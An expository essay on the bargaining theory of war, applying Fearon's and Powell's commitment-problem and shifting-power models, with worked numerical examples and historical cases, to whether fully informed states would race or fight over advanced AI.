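# Commitment problems and shifting power as causes of conflict over AI when all sides are fully informed

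## Why war is a puzzle, and what complete information means

The bargaining theory of war, a branch of political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, often a piece of territory. They can divide it by agreement, or they can fight over it, losing lives and wealth. Theorists want to know why states so often fight. One reason is that a state misjudges its rival's strength or will to fight and asks for too much. But war can also occur when nobody misjudges anything. Both states prefer a deal to a war, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking the deal, and nothing can stop it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest in it because a country that builds much more capable AI than its rivals could become much stronger than they are, and the rivals may see this coming.

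### The inefficiency puzzle

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, set out the puzzle in the form that most later work uses. Wars bring heavy losses, and everyone knows this, yet wars keep happening. One explanation is that leaders are irrational. Another is that they start wars whose losses fall on soldiers and taxpayers. A third is that leaders who weigh all the losses and act rationally for their states can still end up at war. Fearon studied only the third, though he granted that irrational and selfish leaders matter a good deal in practice.

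Fearon argues that a state can expect to gain more than it loses from a war and still do better by settling. Many scholars had thought the expected gain was enough to explain why a sensible leader fights. Suppose a war ends with the border thirty miles further west. Both states would have done better to move the border thirty miles on the first day and keep their armies at home. This is true of the winner as well as the loser, however little harm the war does, as long as it does some to each side. Nobody knows on the first day where the border will end up, but two states can agree on terms that reflect each side's chances. To explain a war, one has to show what kept the two governments from such a settlement. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), calls this the inefficiency puzzle.

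The traditional answer is anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority able to enforce agreements between the parties. States have no such authority above them. Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon accepts that anarchy makes war possible but denies that this explains any war. If both sides lose something by fighting, whatever the result, the absence of an enforcer doesn't explain why they would fight rather than bargain. Anarchy helps explain a war only if someone can show how the inability to enforce a particular deal makes that deal collapse.

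### One round of bargaining, with numbers

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a stake worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole stake with probability p = 0.5, but the war destroys a fraction d = 0.2 of it whoever wins. A's expected return from war is p(1 − d) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.4. Together they can expect 0.8 from war and 1 from peace. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.4 to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than 0.6, since B then keeps more than 0.4. Any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore makes both states better off than fighting. This interval is called the bargaining range, and its width, 0.2, equals the fraction of the stake that war would destroy.

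Fearon makes the same point with two people who must divide $100. Either can go to war instead of settling. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both do better under any split that gives each at least $31.

A range of good deals does not guarantee that the two sides will agree on one, but a single round of bargaining shows how they can. In the version Powell uses, A starts with some share of the stake, say 0.3, and B makes one offer. A can accept it, reject it or go to war. A expects 0.4 from fighting, and B knows that A will attack unless it is offered at least that much. If B offers 0.4, A gains nothing by fighting (a slightly larger offer would make it prefer peace), and B keeps 0.6. B expects only 0.4 from war, so it makes the offer.

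The result does not depend on the numbers. Conceding leaves B with 1 − p(1 − d). Fighting gives B (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the same as 1 − p(1 − d) − d. The difference is d, and p has dropped out. B's offer holds A to what A would have got by fighting, so whatever the two save by staying at peace goes to B, however much B had to give up. With d fixed at 0.2:

| A's chance of winning (p) | A expects from war | B expects from war | B keeps if it concedes | B gains by conceding |
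|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B likes the outcome less as A grows stronger, but it would not do better by fighting at any value of p. If A made the demand instead, as in Fearon's version, the round would also end in peace, but A would leave B only what B expects from war and keep the saving itself.

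A state that is certain to lose a war still has something to bargain with, because it can inflict losses on the winner. Slantchev makes this point in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes from 2014, and the bottom row of the table illustrates it. Slantchev also shows that two states can never both prefer war to what they already hold. In the first row, each would have to hold less than 0.4 to prefer war, but their shares must add up to 1.

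Fearon lists three modest conditions under which a bargaining range exists. First, there is some true probability that A would win, and both states know that there is, even if they are unsure what it is. Second, neither state prefers a coin flip for the whole stake to half of it for certain. Third, the stake can be divided finely, or the states can make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. It also matters that the game has only one round. The game ends when the division takes effect, so neither state has to keep a promise.

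If such deals exist, something must prevent states from making them, and Fearon considers three obstacles. States may have private information about their own strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, which keeps them from finding a deal both would accept. They may be unable to trust each other to uphold a deal that one of them will later want to break. Or the stake may be hard to divide, as a throne is. Fearon finds this last explanation the least convincing, and Powell treats it as really a commitment problem.

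### What complete information covers

Theorists study commitment problems on their own by assuming that no side has private information. They call this assumption complete information, and readers can easily take it to mean more than it does.

The term "complete information" comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, described incomplete information as a lack of knowledge about the rules of the game: what each player gains or loses in each outcome, what each can do, or how much the others know. Two states therefore have complete information when each knows both sides' capabilities, payoffs and options, and knows that the other knows them too.

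That last clause matters because a state's choices can depend on what it thinks the other side knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but now they all know that everyone knows. In the bargaining game, B offers exactly 0.4 because it knows what war is worth to A. If A were unsure whether B knew this, A might reject the offer in the hope of convincing B that it was stronger than it is.

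States can have complete information without knowing the future. Harsanyi distinguished knowledge of the rules from knowledge of how chance events have turned out. In the example above, neither state knows who would win the war, but both give each side a one-half chance. Powell writes that under complete information the states attach the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. Complete information is therefore compatible with nobody knowing whether human-level AI will arrive, provided that everyone gives it the same chance.

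Shared uncertainty of this kind does not prevent a peaceful deal in the way private information can. Suppose A is developing a weapon that will work with probability 0.3. If it works, A's chance of winning a war is 0.9; if it fails, 0.5. Neither state knows whether the weapon will work, but both agree on the 0.3. A's overall chance of winning is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. War is worth about 0.5 to A, so B can avoid war by conceding that much. B keeps about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 if it fought.

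Now suppose A tests the weapon in secret and B cannot tell whether it worked. If it worked, A expects 0.72 from war. If it failed, A expects 0.4 but would like B to believe it worked. An offer of 0.72 would guarantee peace and leave B with 0.28. An offer of 0.4 would satisfy A if the weapon failed and lead to war if it worked, which gives B 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.08, or about 0.44 on average. B therefore makes the lower offer and runs a 30 percent risk of war. The odds that the weapon works are the same as in the first example, but here A has seen the result and B has not.

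The term "complete information" has two senses. Harsanyi developed a method for rewriting games with private information as games in which chance assigns each player's private information according to probabilities that everyone knows. He counted the rewritten game as one of complete information, although the players still have secrets. Fearon and Powell use the term more strictly, for situations in which no state has private information, and only this strict sense isolates commitment problems.

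Requiring both sides to agree on the odds is a strong assumption. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to disagree*, proved that if two people start from the same prior beliefs, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Fearon relies on Harsanyi's related argument that rational agents with the same information should reach the same odds. If two general staffs read identical files and still disagree, Fearon attributes the disagreement to the limits of human reasoning and does not count it as a rational explanation of war.

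This sort of disagreement may be normal with AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about its AI, notes that writers on the subject differ dramatically over the likelihood of preventive conflict, which is conflict started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Secret information can explain little of this disagreement. Two governments that disagreed in the same way would lack complete information even if they hid nothing from each other.

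Complete information also does not help anyone enforce an agreement. In David Hume's story of two farmers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, the farmers' corn ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to bring in the whole crop. Both would gain from helping each other. But the farmer whose corn ripens later knows that her neighbour will have no reason to help her once his own harvest is in. So she does not help him, he does not help her, and part of both crops rots. Neither farmer is mistaken about anything. She refuses because she understands his incentives, and she would change her mind only if something bound him to return the favour.

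Slantchev calls the assumption that states know everything about their situation "heroic", and no one in this literature defends it as a description of real governments. Powell uses it because real conflicts mix secrets with broken promises, and removing the secrets lets one see whether the broken promises alone would have been enough to cause a fight.

### Advanced AI and the question it raises

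Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Neither term is precise. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon writes that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is closer to a placeholder than a definition, since nobody can describe in advance what it would do. Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what such a system could not do.

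Strategists worry most about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could provide one, because the holder would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. Fearon is doubtful too, because a nuclear-armed state without AGI could still destroy some of an attacker's cities.

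In the bargaining game, a decisive strategic advantage for A would mean that p is close to 1 and that A would lose almost nothing by fighting. A would then accept only a settlement that gave it nearly the whole stake. The single round still ends without a war, because B loses almost all of the stake either way and is better off avoiding the fighting. The danger of war comes earlier, while B can still resist and can foresee A's advantage, but a single-round game leaves out that earlier period.

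*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's puzzle to superintelligence, argues that the commitment problems here are unusually severe because the first country to build such a system might gain this kind of advantage. Whether that is right depends on why rivals fear American AI, and Patell and Guest distinguish two possible reasons. Rivals may fear it only because they cannot tell what the United States would do with it. That is an information problem, which would disappear if states knew each other's motives and capabilities. But they may also fear it because a much stronger United States would have reason to break its promises, and then knowing more would not reassure them.

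The same doubt applies to racing, the effort to build advanced AI before a rival does. Like war, racing uses up resources that both sides could have kept by agreeing to go slower. Suppose two rivals held no secrets from each other, gave the same odds on when AGI would arrive and what it could do, and both knew this. Would they still fight over AI, or race to build it?

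## Hidden information, indivisible prizes and commitment problems compared

Fearon's three obstacles to a settlement were private information, promises that nobody can enforce, and stakes that are hard to divide. To tell them apart, one can ask whether the conflict would still happen if both sides knew every relevant fact. Powell calls the conflict a purely informational problem if it would not, and a pure commitment problem if it would.

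Like Hume's two farmers, the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are fully informed. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that better understanding or communication would not help them. It would help if one player could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other did.

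Conflict can persist after full disclosure for reasons other than commitment problems. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives miscoordination as one such reason: two parties each commit in advance to accept only certain settlements, guess wrongly about what the other has committed to, and clash. Powell mentions a related possibility, in which peace and war are both stable outcomes and the parties end up at war. He considers this a weak explanation unless someone can say why they would reach the worse outcome.

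### Why states keep facts to themselves

A state that does not know its rival's strength can offer more to make refusal less likely, or offer less and keep more for itself if the rival accepts. In the earlier example of the secretly tested weapon, B made the low offer of 0.4 and accepted some risk of war. B would switch to the safe offer of 0.72 only if it thought the weapon had at least a 62 percent chance of working.

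If A let B watch the test, the risk would disappear. B would offer 0.72 after a success and 0.4 after a failure, and A would accept either. B's average return would rise from about 0.44 to 0.50. A's would not change, since B offers A only what A could get by fighting. So A has little to gain from openness in this game, and any disadvantage to revealing the weapon would be enough reason for A to keep it secret.

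Talking does not solve the problem either. A wants B to believe that the weapon worked whether or not it did, so B learns nothing when A says it worked. Fearon finds the same problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian move against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. To be believed, a state may have to take a step that a weaker or less determined state would not dare to take, such as mobilizing troops, and this can itself make war more likely.

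Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the two states disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If Russia had known this too, it might have conceded more, but Japan could not convince Russia simply by saying that its army was good.

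Some facts are also dangerous to reveal, because the evidence that proves a state's strength may show an enemy where to strike. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study a way around this problem, in which computer agents reveal private information only if the other side has committed to certain terms. This works only if the parties can make binding promises, so resolving a conflict caused by private information may still require the ability to commit.

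### Would faster progress make AI safer?

AI gives rivals much to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellites can help a government estimate a rival's data-center capacity, but not determine which algorithms run there or what the resulting systems can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems through hidden cyberattacks. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

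Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks this kind of ambiguity is the main danger. In her chapter of the 2025 Perry World House collection, she argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or how they would respond to pressure. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period. If rivals could also watch each other's progress, they would make fewer mistakes, and AGI might help by forecasting how each side would read a sanction or a blockade.

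The argument depends on moderate openness. Kreps assumes that the main governments and companies can see test results, the scale of training runs and similar signs of each other's capability, but not each other's code. She also expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress may be hard to see whether it is fast or slow. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that AGI might not emerge at one identifiable moment or in a way outsiders could observe.

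Accurate information can also give states a reason to fight, which complicates the assumption that they fight mainly because they misread each other. If China could see from perfectly reliable data that the United States would have a decisive strategic advantage in two years, it would have more reason to act than if it were unsure. Kreps writes that arms races produce a fear that "waiting could mean facing a stronger adversary later", but she treats the fear as a product of uncertainty, although an accurate forecast can equally produce it. Rendall and colleagues list uncertainty about the balance of power and fear that it is shifting as separate dangers, and faster progress could reduce the first while making the second worse.

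Openness also needs enforcement. Kreps acknowledges that a state would be at a disadvantage if it revealed its progress while its rival hid its own, which she calls a prisoner's dilemma. She hopes that states will open up in small, verifiable steps. This may well work where cheating brings little advantage, but it is least reliable when a secret lead could be decisive.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, points out that a state would have a motive to race only if it knew that superintelligence might bring a decisive military advantage. Sharing facts can therefore create a conflict as well as prevent one.

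### Long wars and the case of 1939

One of Powell's two objections to explaining war by private information is that it does not explain long wars well. If states fight because they disagree about their strength, fighting ought to settle the disagreement. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon, who studied these wars, observed that after a few years both sides usually know each other's abilities, tactics and resolve quite well. Wars between states fit the informational account better. The 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only six lasted five years or more.

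The other complaint is that informational accounts misread some wars, above all the one that began in 1939. In the single-round game, a state that knows what its rival will accept always prefers to concede it, however much that is. On this view, Britain should have fought only because it was unsure what Hitler wanted and offered too little. Britain was unsure for much of the 1930s, and it and France made growing concessions that they hoped would satisfy him. But after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became readier to fight as they grew more confident about what they were facing. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, told the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East.

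Powell argues that even if Germany was the ignorant party, its ignorance affected only the date of the war. On 25 August Hitler ordered an attack on Poland and called it off within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Six days later he still expected Britain and France to stay out. Powell thinks Hitler would probably not have pressed Poland that spring had he known that Britain would stand firm. But in the summer of 1940, Powell points out, Hitler attacked Britain knowing that it was standing firm.

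The evidence from 1940 is weaker than Powell suggests, since France had fallen by then and Britain looked much easier to beat. Hitler's prewar plans are better evidence. In May 1939 he told his commanders that he doubted a lasting peace with Britain was possible, and that the armaments for a showdown would be ready by 1943 or 1944. If Powell is right, full information would have changed when the war started but would not have prevented it, though nobody can test this.

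### A prize that only one state can hold

Indivisible stakes seem to be another reason fully informed states might fight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail* that a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would be an indivisible stake if he is right, only one state can hold such a system, and the other gets nothing.

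With the earlier numbers, A and B have even chances in a war and each expects 0.4 from fighting. If one side simply gets the superintelligence, the other gets 0 and prefers war. Neither can be offered a share of 0.5, so the bargaining range appears to be empty.

Powell shows that two states can both do better than war even when the prize cannot be divided. If they are equally likely to win a prize worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Each expects 0.5 from tossing a coin for the prize, because the coin gives them the same chances as the war and destroys nothing. The same reasoning applies to uneven odds. If A would win a war with probability p, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, A expects p(1 − d) from fighting and p from a lottery with the same odds. B expects (1 − p)(1 − d) from fighting and 1 − p from the lottery. Both do better with the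 lottery as long as d is above zero and each has some chance of winning. At p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, A expects 0.90 instead of 0.72, and B expects 0.10 instead of 0.08.

The proof also covers more complicated conflicts. However long the fighting lasts and however many turns it takes, each side has some probability of getting the prize, and fighting causes some expected loss. A lottery can give each side the same probability without the loss. Complete information matters here because the two sides must agree on those probabilities.

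If B loses the lottery, it has nothing, and war is still worth 0.4 to it, so it fights. A can foresee this and has no reason to treat the lottery as a settlement. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. Both states prefer the lottery to war, but the loser will not honor the result. Powell therefore counts indivisibility as a commitment problem and reduces Fearon's three explanations to two.

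People sometimes honor the result of a lottery even when no court can enforce it. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families and so avoided wars. Presumably it helps that there is always another contract, because a family that ignores one draw can expect trouble at the next. The loser of a draw for superintelligence might never get another chance.

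### Could two states share it?

Fearon doubts that many stakes are really indivisible, since states can usually trade one issue for another or pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Where states fail to divide something, Fearon usually blames domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne. Two princes could in principle have taken turns on it, but no one at home would have accepted that.

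The same doubt applies to superintelligence. Even if only one state can run the system, the wealth it produces can be divided like any other wealth. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China compete for a decisive strategic advantage. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each side values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each side would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

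| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

These gains come from avoiding risk, so they would exist even if the contest destroyed nothing. They shrink as the outcome becomes clearer, which is why Forethought favors an early deal. The figures depend heavily on how states value resources. A government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival would gain less from an equal split than one that wants to be rich.

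Control is harder to divide than wealth. If the United States ran the system and sent China half of what it produced, China would depend on the United States to keep sending that share. Running the system jointly would give China more protection, provided that neither partner could seize the system or secretly build another.

Sharing also changes which side has a reason to cheat. In the lottery, the loser breaks the deal because it can still fight. Once its rival has superintelligence, the loser may be unable to fight, and it is the winner that has a reason to break its promise to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) gives the example of two countries that would both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of everything to a 20 percent chance of having it all. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has any incentive to share. Forethought suggests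 ways to hold the winner to its promise, including a jointly built enforcement force run by AI, but acknowledges that they would be largely untested when states had to rely on them. Patell and Guest think that credible restraint would be difficult, though perhaps feasible, if rivals were confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. A rival that doubts the promise has to decide how to respond before it loses the ability to fight.

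## How an expected shift in power leads to war

In a single round of bargaining neither state has to keep a promise. Powell brings promises in by letting the two states divide the same stake again in every round, without end, like a province that yields a harvest each year. In each round B offers A a share, and A accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war is p in the first round. It rises to p + D in the second and stays there. Both states know this from the start, and neither can change it except by going to war. (A shift that comes from a state's own investment is a different problem, since the state could choose not to invest.)

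War can happen at most once. The winner takes the stake in every round from then on and the loser gets nothing, but the fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of what each round would have yielded.

States also care somewhat less about the future than about the present. If their discount factor is 0.95, a gain of 1 in the next round is worth 0.95 today, and the same gain one round later is worth 0.95 × 0.95. Getting the whole stake in every round forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

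### A promise that A would break

Take p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, as before, and let D = 0.4, so that A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If B fights in the first round, it has an even chance of getting four-fifths of the stake forever, which is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8.0. The war is also worth 8.0 to A, so together they would have 16 instead of 20.

An even split in every round would give each of them 10, and both would prefer that to war. But A would not stick to it. From the second round on, A expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 14.4 from fighting, so it will insist on 0.72 of the stake in each round. B will give in, because it would get only 0.08 a round by fighting. B can foresee this in the first round, so it has no reason to believe A's promise of an even split.

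A can make a smaller offer that B would believe, which is to let B have the whole stake in the first round, worth 1. From the second round on, B can count on 0.28 a round, the part that A could not get even by fighting. That is worth 5.6 at the start of the second round and 0.95 × 5.6 = 5.32 at the start of the first. Waiting therefore gives B at most 1 + 5.32 = 6.32, while fighting gives it 8.0, so B attacks.

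A would willingly give B more to prevent this, because war in the first round gives A 8.0 and peace on these terms would give it 13.68. A could give up another 1.68, raising B's total to 8.0, and still have 12. But A has already given up the entire first-round stake, so any further concession would have to come later, when A will no longer have a reason to make it.

Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* likens this to a shortage of ready money. Access to capital markets or help from a third party could make war less likely by letting A pay more in advance, but a lender would need some way to make A repay.

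Repeated dealings will not keep A honest here, though they often do for people who have to keep working together. The worst punishment B can inflict is war, and once A is strong, war is worth more to A than the even split it promised to respect. Powell (2004) points out in *The Inefficient Use of Power* that patient players can always sustain some efficient arrangement if their situation is the same in every round, but here A grows stronger between rounds.

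### Powell's inefficiency condition

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Write V for the value of the whole stake from now on, and δ for the discount factor. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what A and B can each secure by fighting in round t. The most that B can get by waiting is everything there is, minus what A will be able to secure in the next round. So B fights if

M_B(t) > V − δM_A(t+1).

Subtracting M_A(t) from both sides and rearranging gives what Powell calls the inefficiency condition:

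δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side is the power shift, which is how much more A can secure by fighting in the next round than in this one. The right side is the surplus the two states save by not fighting. War follows when the power shift is larger than that surplus. In the example, the shift is 13.68 − 8.0 = 5.68 and the surplus is 4.

Powell also explains this by adding up what each side can secure. B can secure 8.0 now, and A can secure 14.4 in the next round, which is worth 13.68 today. The total is 21.68, but only 20 is available.

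Changing either D or d can make peace possible. The table keeps p at 0.5 and the discount factor at 0.95.

| Rise in A's chance (D) | Share destroyed by war (d) | B gets by fighting now | B gets at most by waiting | Power shift | Surplus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 6.32 | 5.68 | 4.0 | War |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 9.36 | 2.64 | 4.0 | Peace possible |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 8.03 | 4.97 | 6.0 | Peace possible |

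In the second row, A's chance of winning rises only to 0.7, so A can later insist on 0.56 of the stake and B keeps 0.44. In the third row, A becomes as strong as in the first, but war does more damage. The extra damage lowers both what B could get by fighting now and what A can demand later.

The condition becomes very simple when states are patient. As the discount factor approaches 1, a single round hardly matters beside all the later ones, and war follows when

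D(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what A gains per round by becoming stronger, and the right side is what a war would destroy per round. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, patient states fight when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is about 0.29, because B's getting the whole stake in the first round then makes up for part of its later loss.

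The condition contains the odds of winning, the damage done by war and the states' patience, and both sides know all of them. Showing B more of A's plans or weapons would therefore not help prevent war. B would stay at peace in the first round if it did not know that A was about to grow stronger. Fearon notes that this kind of war happens partly because the two states agree about their relative power.

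### The same mechanism inside a country

Powell found this structure in work on seemingly unrelated subjects. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of coups, a poor majority governs, and a rich elite can overthrow it with little loss during an economic slump. The majority would like to buy the elite off with low taxes, but it cannot set taxes below zero, so one year of low taxes may not be enough. Once the economy recovers, the elite can no longer threaten a coup, and the majority will raise taxes again. The elite expects this and seizes power during the slump.

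A shift of power at home can also cause a war abroad. Powell considers a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins than if it makes a deal. Suppose its country has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the stake. The faction has a 30 percent chance of keeping office after a deal and a 90 percent chance after a victory. Whichever faction governs must give the other at least a tenth of the country's share.

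The country as a whole would do better with any share above 0.4 than with a war. The ruling faction would need about 0.96 to give up the war, because after a deal it would probably lose office and most of the benefit. The other state will not concede more than 0.6, so the two states fight. Both factions would gain if the one out of office could commit to treating its rival well after taking over, but it has no way to do so.

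Powell shows that the condition also applies to wars in which each side wants to strike first, and to disputes over places that make whoever holds them stronger, such as the Golan Heights.

### When war would destroy half the stake

The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power must be to cause it. Rearranged for patient states, the condition is D > d/(1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the stake, a rise of just over 0.11 in A's chance of winning is enough. If it destroys a third, the rise must be more than 0.5, which is impossible if the two sides start out even. If it destroys half, the rise must be more than 1, which is impossible from any starting point.

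The condition therefore cannot hold once war destroys half the stake, however patient the states are. Even a state certain to win could then secure no more than half of the total by fighting, so what B can secure today and what A can secure tomorrow cannot add up to more than the whole.

This result assumes that the loser gets zero, so all the damage comes out of the winner's prize. That limits the reassurance it seems to offer about nuclear war, which would plausibly destroy more than half of anything two states might fight over. Suppose instead that the winner takes the whole stake undamaged, the loser suffers a further loss as large as the stake, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

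A patient B expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round from fighting now. After the shift, A can secure 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves B at most 0.2. B therefore fights, even though the war does as much damage as the whole stake is worth. A state may accept a very destructive war if it expects most of the destruction to fall on its enemy.

The limit also assumes that all-out war is the only way to attack. Suppose such a war would destroy 60 percent of the stake, and A's chance of winning it is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If B does nothing, it will have to give A 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of the stake each round. If B could destroy the source of A's new strength in a raid, A's chance would stay at 0.5 and B would have to give it only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The raid is worth making if B's losses from it, including any risk of setting off the larger war, come to less than 0.16 of the stake per round. The damage an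 all-out war would do is therefore a poor guide to whether B will attack when it can make a more limited attack.

### How hard a bargain A drives

B makes all the offers in these examples, so it keeps everything the two states save by staying at peace, as it did in the single round. No other way of bargaining gives B more reason to wait, so if B still prefers to fight, it would also fight under any other.

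In Fearon's earlier version, the rising state makes all the demands. Once it is strong, it leaves the declining state just enough to prevent a war. In the second row of the table, D = 0.2 and peace was possible. If A makes the demands, it will leave B only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the stake in each round from the second on. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.95 × 4.8 = 5.56 to B, even if A gives it everything in the first round. B gets 8.0 by fighting, so now it attacks.

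Fearon states the condition for war as

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and c_B is what the war costs B. The right side shrinks towards zero as states become more patient, so for very patient states almost any lasting rise in A's strength brings war. One reason is that Fearon treats the cost of war as a single payment, which counts for little beside an endless stream of benefits. But the result would be much the same if war destroyed a fixed share of every round's stake, as in Powell's version. A will leave B only what B could get by fighting, and that falls whenever A grows stronger.

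Powell's condition therefore gives the point beyond which war is certain. Below that point, peace depends on how the states would divide what they save by not fighting. If B expected half of the saving, patient states would fight when D(1 − d) exceeds d/2, as it does in the second row of the table. Similarly, a peaceful deal is always possible above the limit at half the stake, but B may still fight if it expects A to take nearly all of the benefit.

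Fearon observes that B could also avoid the problem if it could commit in advance to fight in the second round rather than accept A's larger demands. A would then gain less from its new strength, and B would not need to attack in the first round. But when the second round came, B would rather give in than fight a war it would probably lose, so it cannot credibly make this threat, just as A cannot credibly promise to limit its demands.

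### Fear of a bad peace

In Fearon's account, a state may start such a war even if it does not expect its rival to attack later. In the first example, B fights to avoid the settlement it would accept if it waited. A would demand 0.72 of the stake, B would agree, and there would be no war in the second round or any later one.

One of Fearon's examples is the American war over Kuwait in 1991. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to raise prices and put pressure on countries that depended on imports, even though it would not have invaded the United States. One could predict higher prices without knowing Saddam Hussein's further ambitions, because any seller with fewer competitors has reason to charge more.

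German and Austrian leaders had a similar fear in 1914 about Russia, whose military power they thought was growing dangerously fast. Russia might never have attacked them, but a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, and they feared this would break up Austria-Hungary from within. Russia could have promised to hold back, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have pushed further without a war, and so would have been tempted to, whether or not it wanted to conquer anyone.

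The case supports only part of the argument. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so they were not simply choosing war while they could still win it. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

To reassure B, A would have to limit its own bargaining power. A promise never to attack would not be enough, even if B believed it, because A could still get what it wanted through bargaining. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, if it can transfer them reliably. He sees this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

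### Slow shifts

The inefficiency condition compares one round with the next, so it seems to require a shift that is sudden as well as large. Speed would matter because, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain in *The Armed Peace*, if the states can renegotiate during the shift, the rising state can extract one small concession after another and avoid war.

The mechanism may therefore not operate often. Powell suggests that the shifts in military power caused by different rates of economic growth are too small to cause war in this way, though he adds that realistic numbers are very hard to find for such simple models. In his later survey he admits that a shift larger than the whole surplus may seem implausible, since a declining state can usually offset some of the shift by spending more on arms. He leaves open how important the mechanism is in practice.

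Krainin (2015) weakens this objection. He derives a condition for war that relatively slow shifts in power can meet if they persist, though the war may come only after some delay. This brings the bargaining theory closer to power transition theory, an older body of work on long-term changes in the balance of power.

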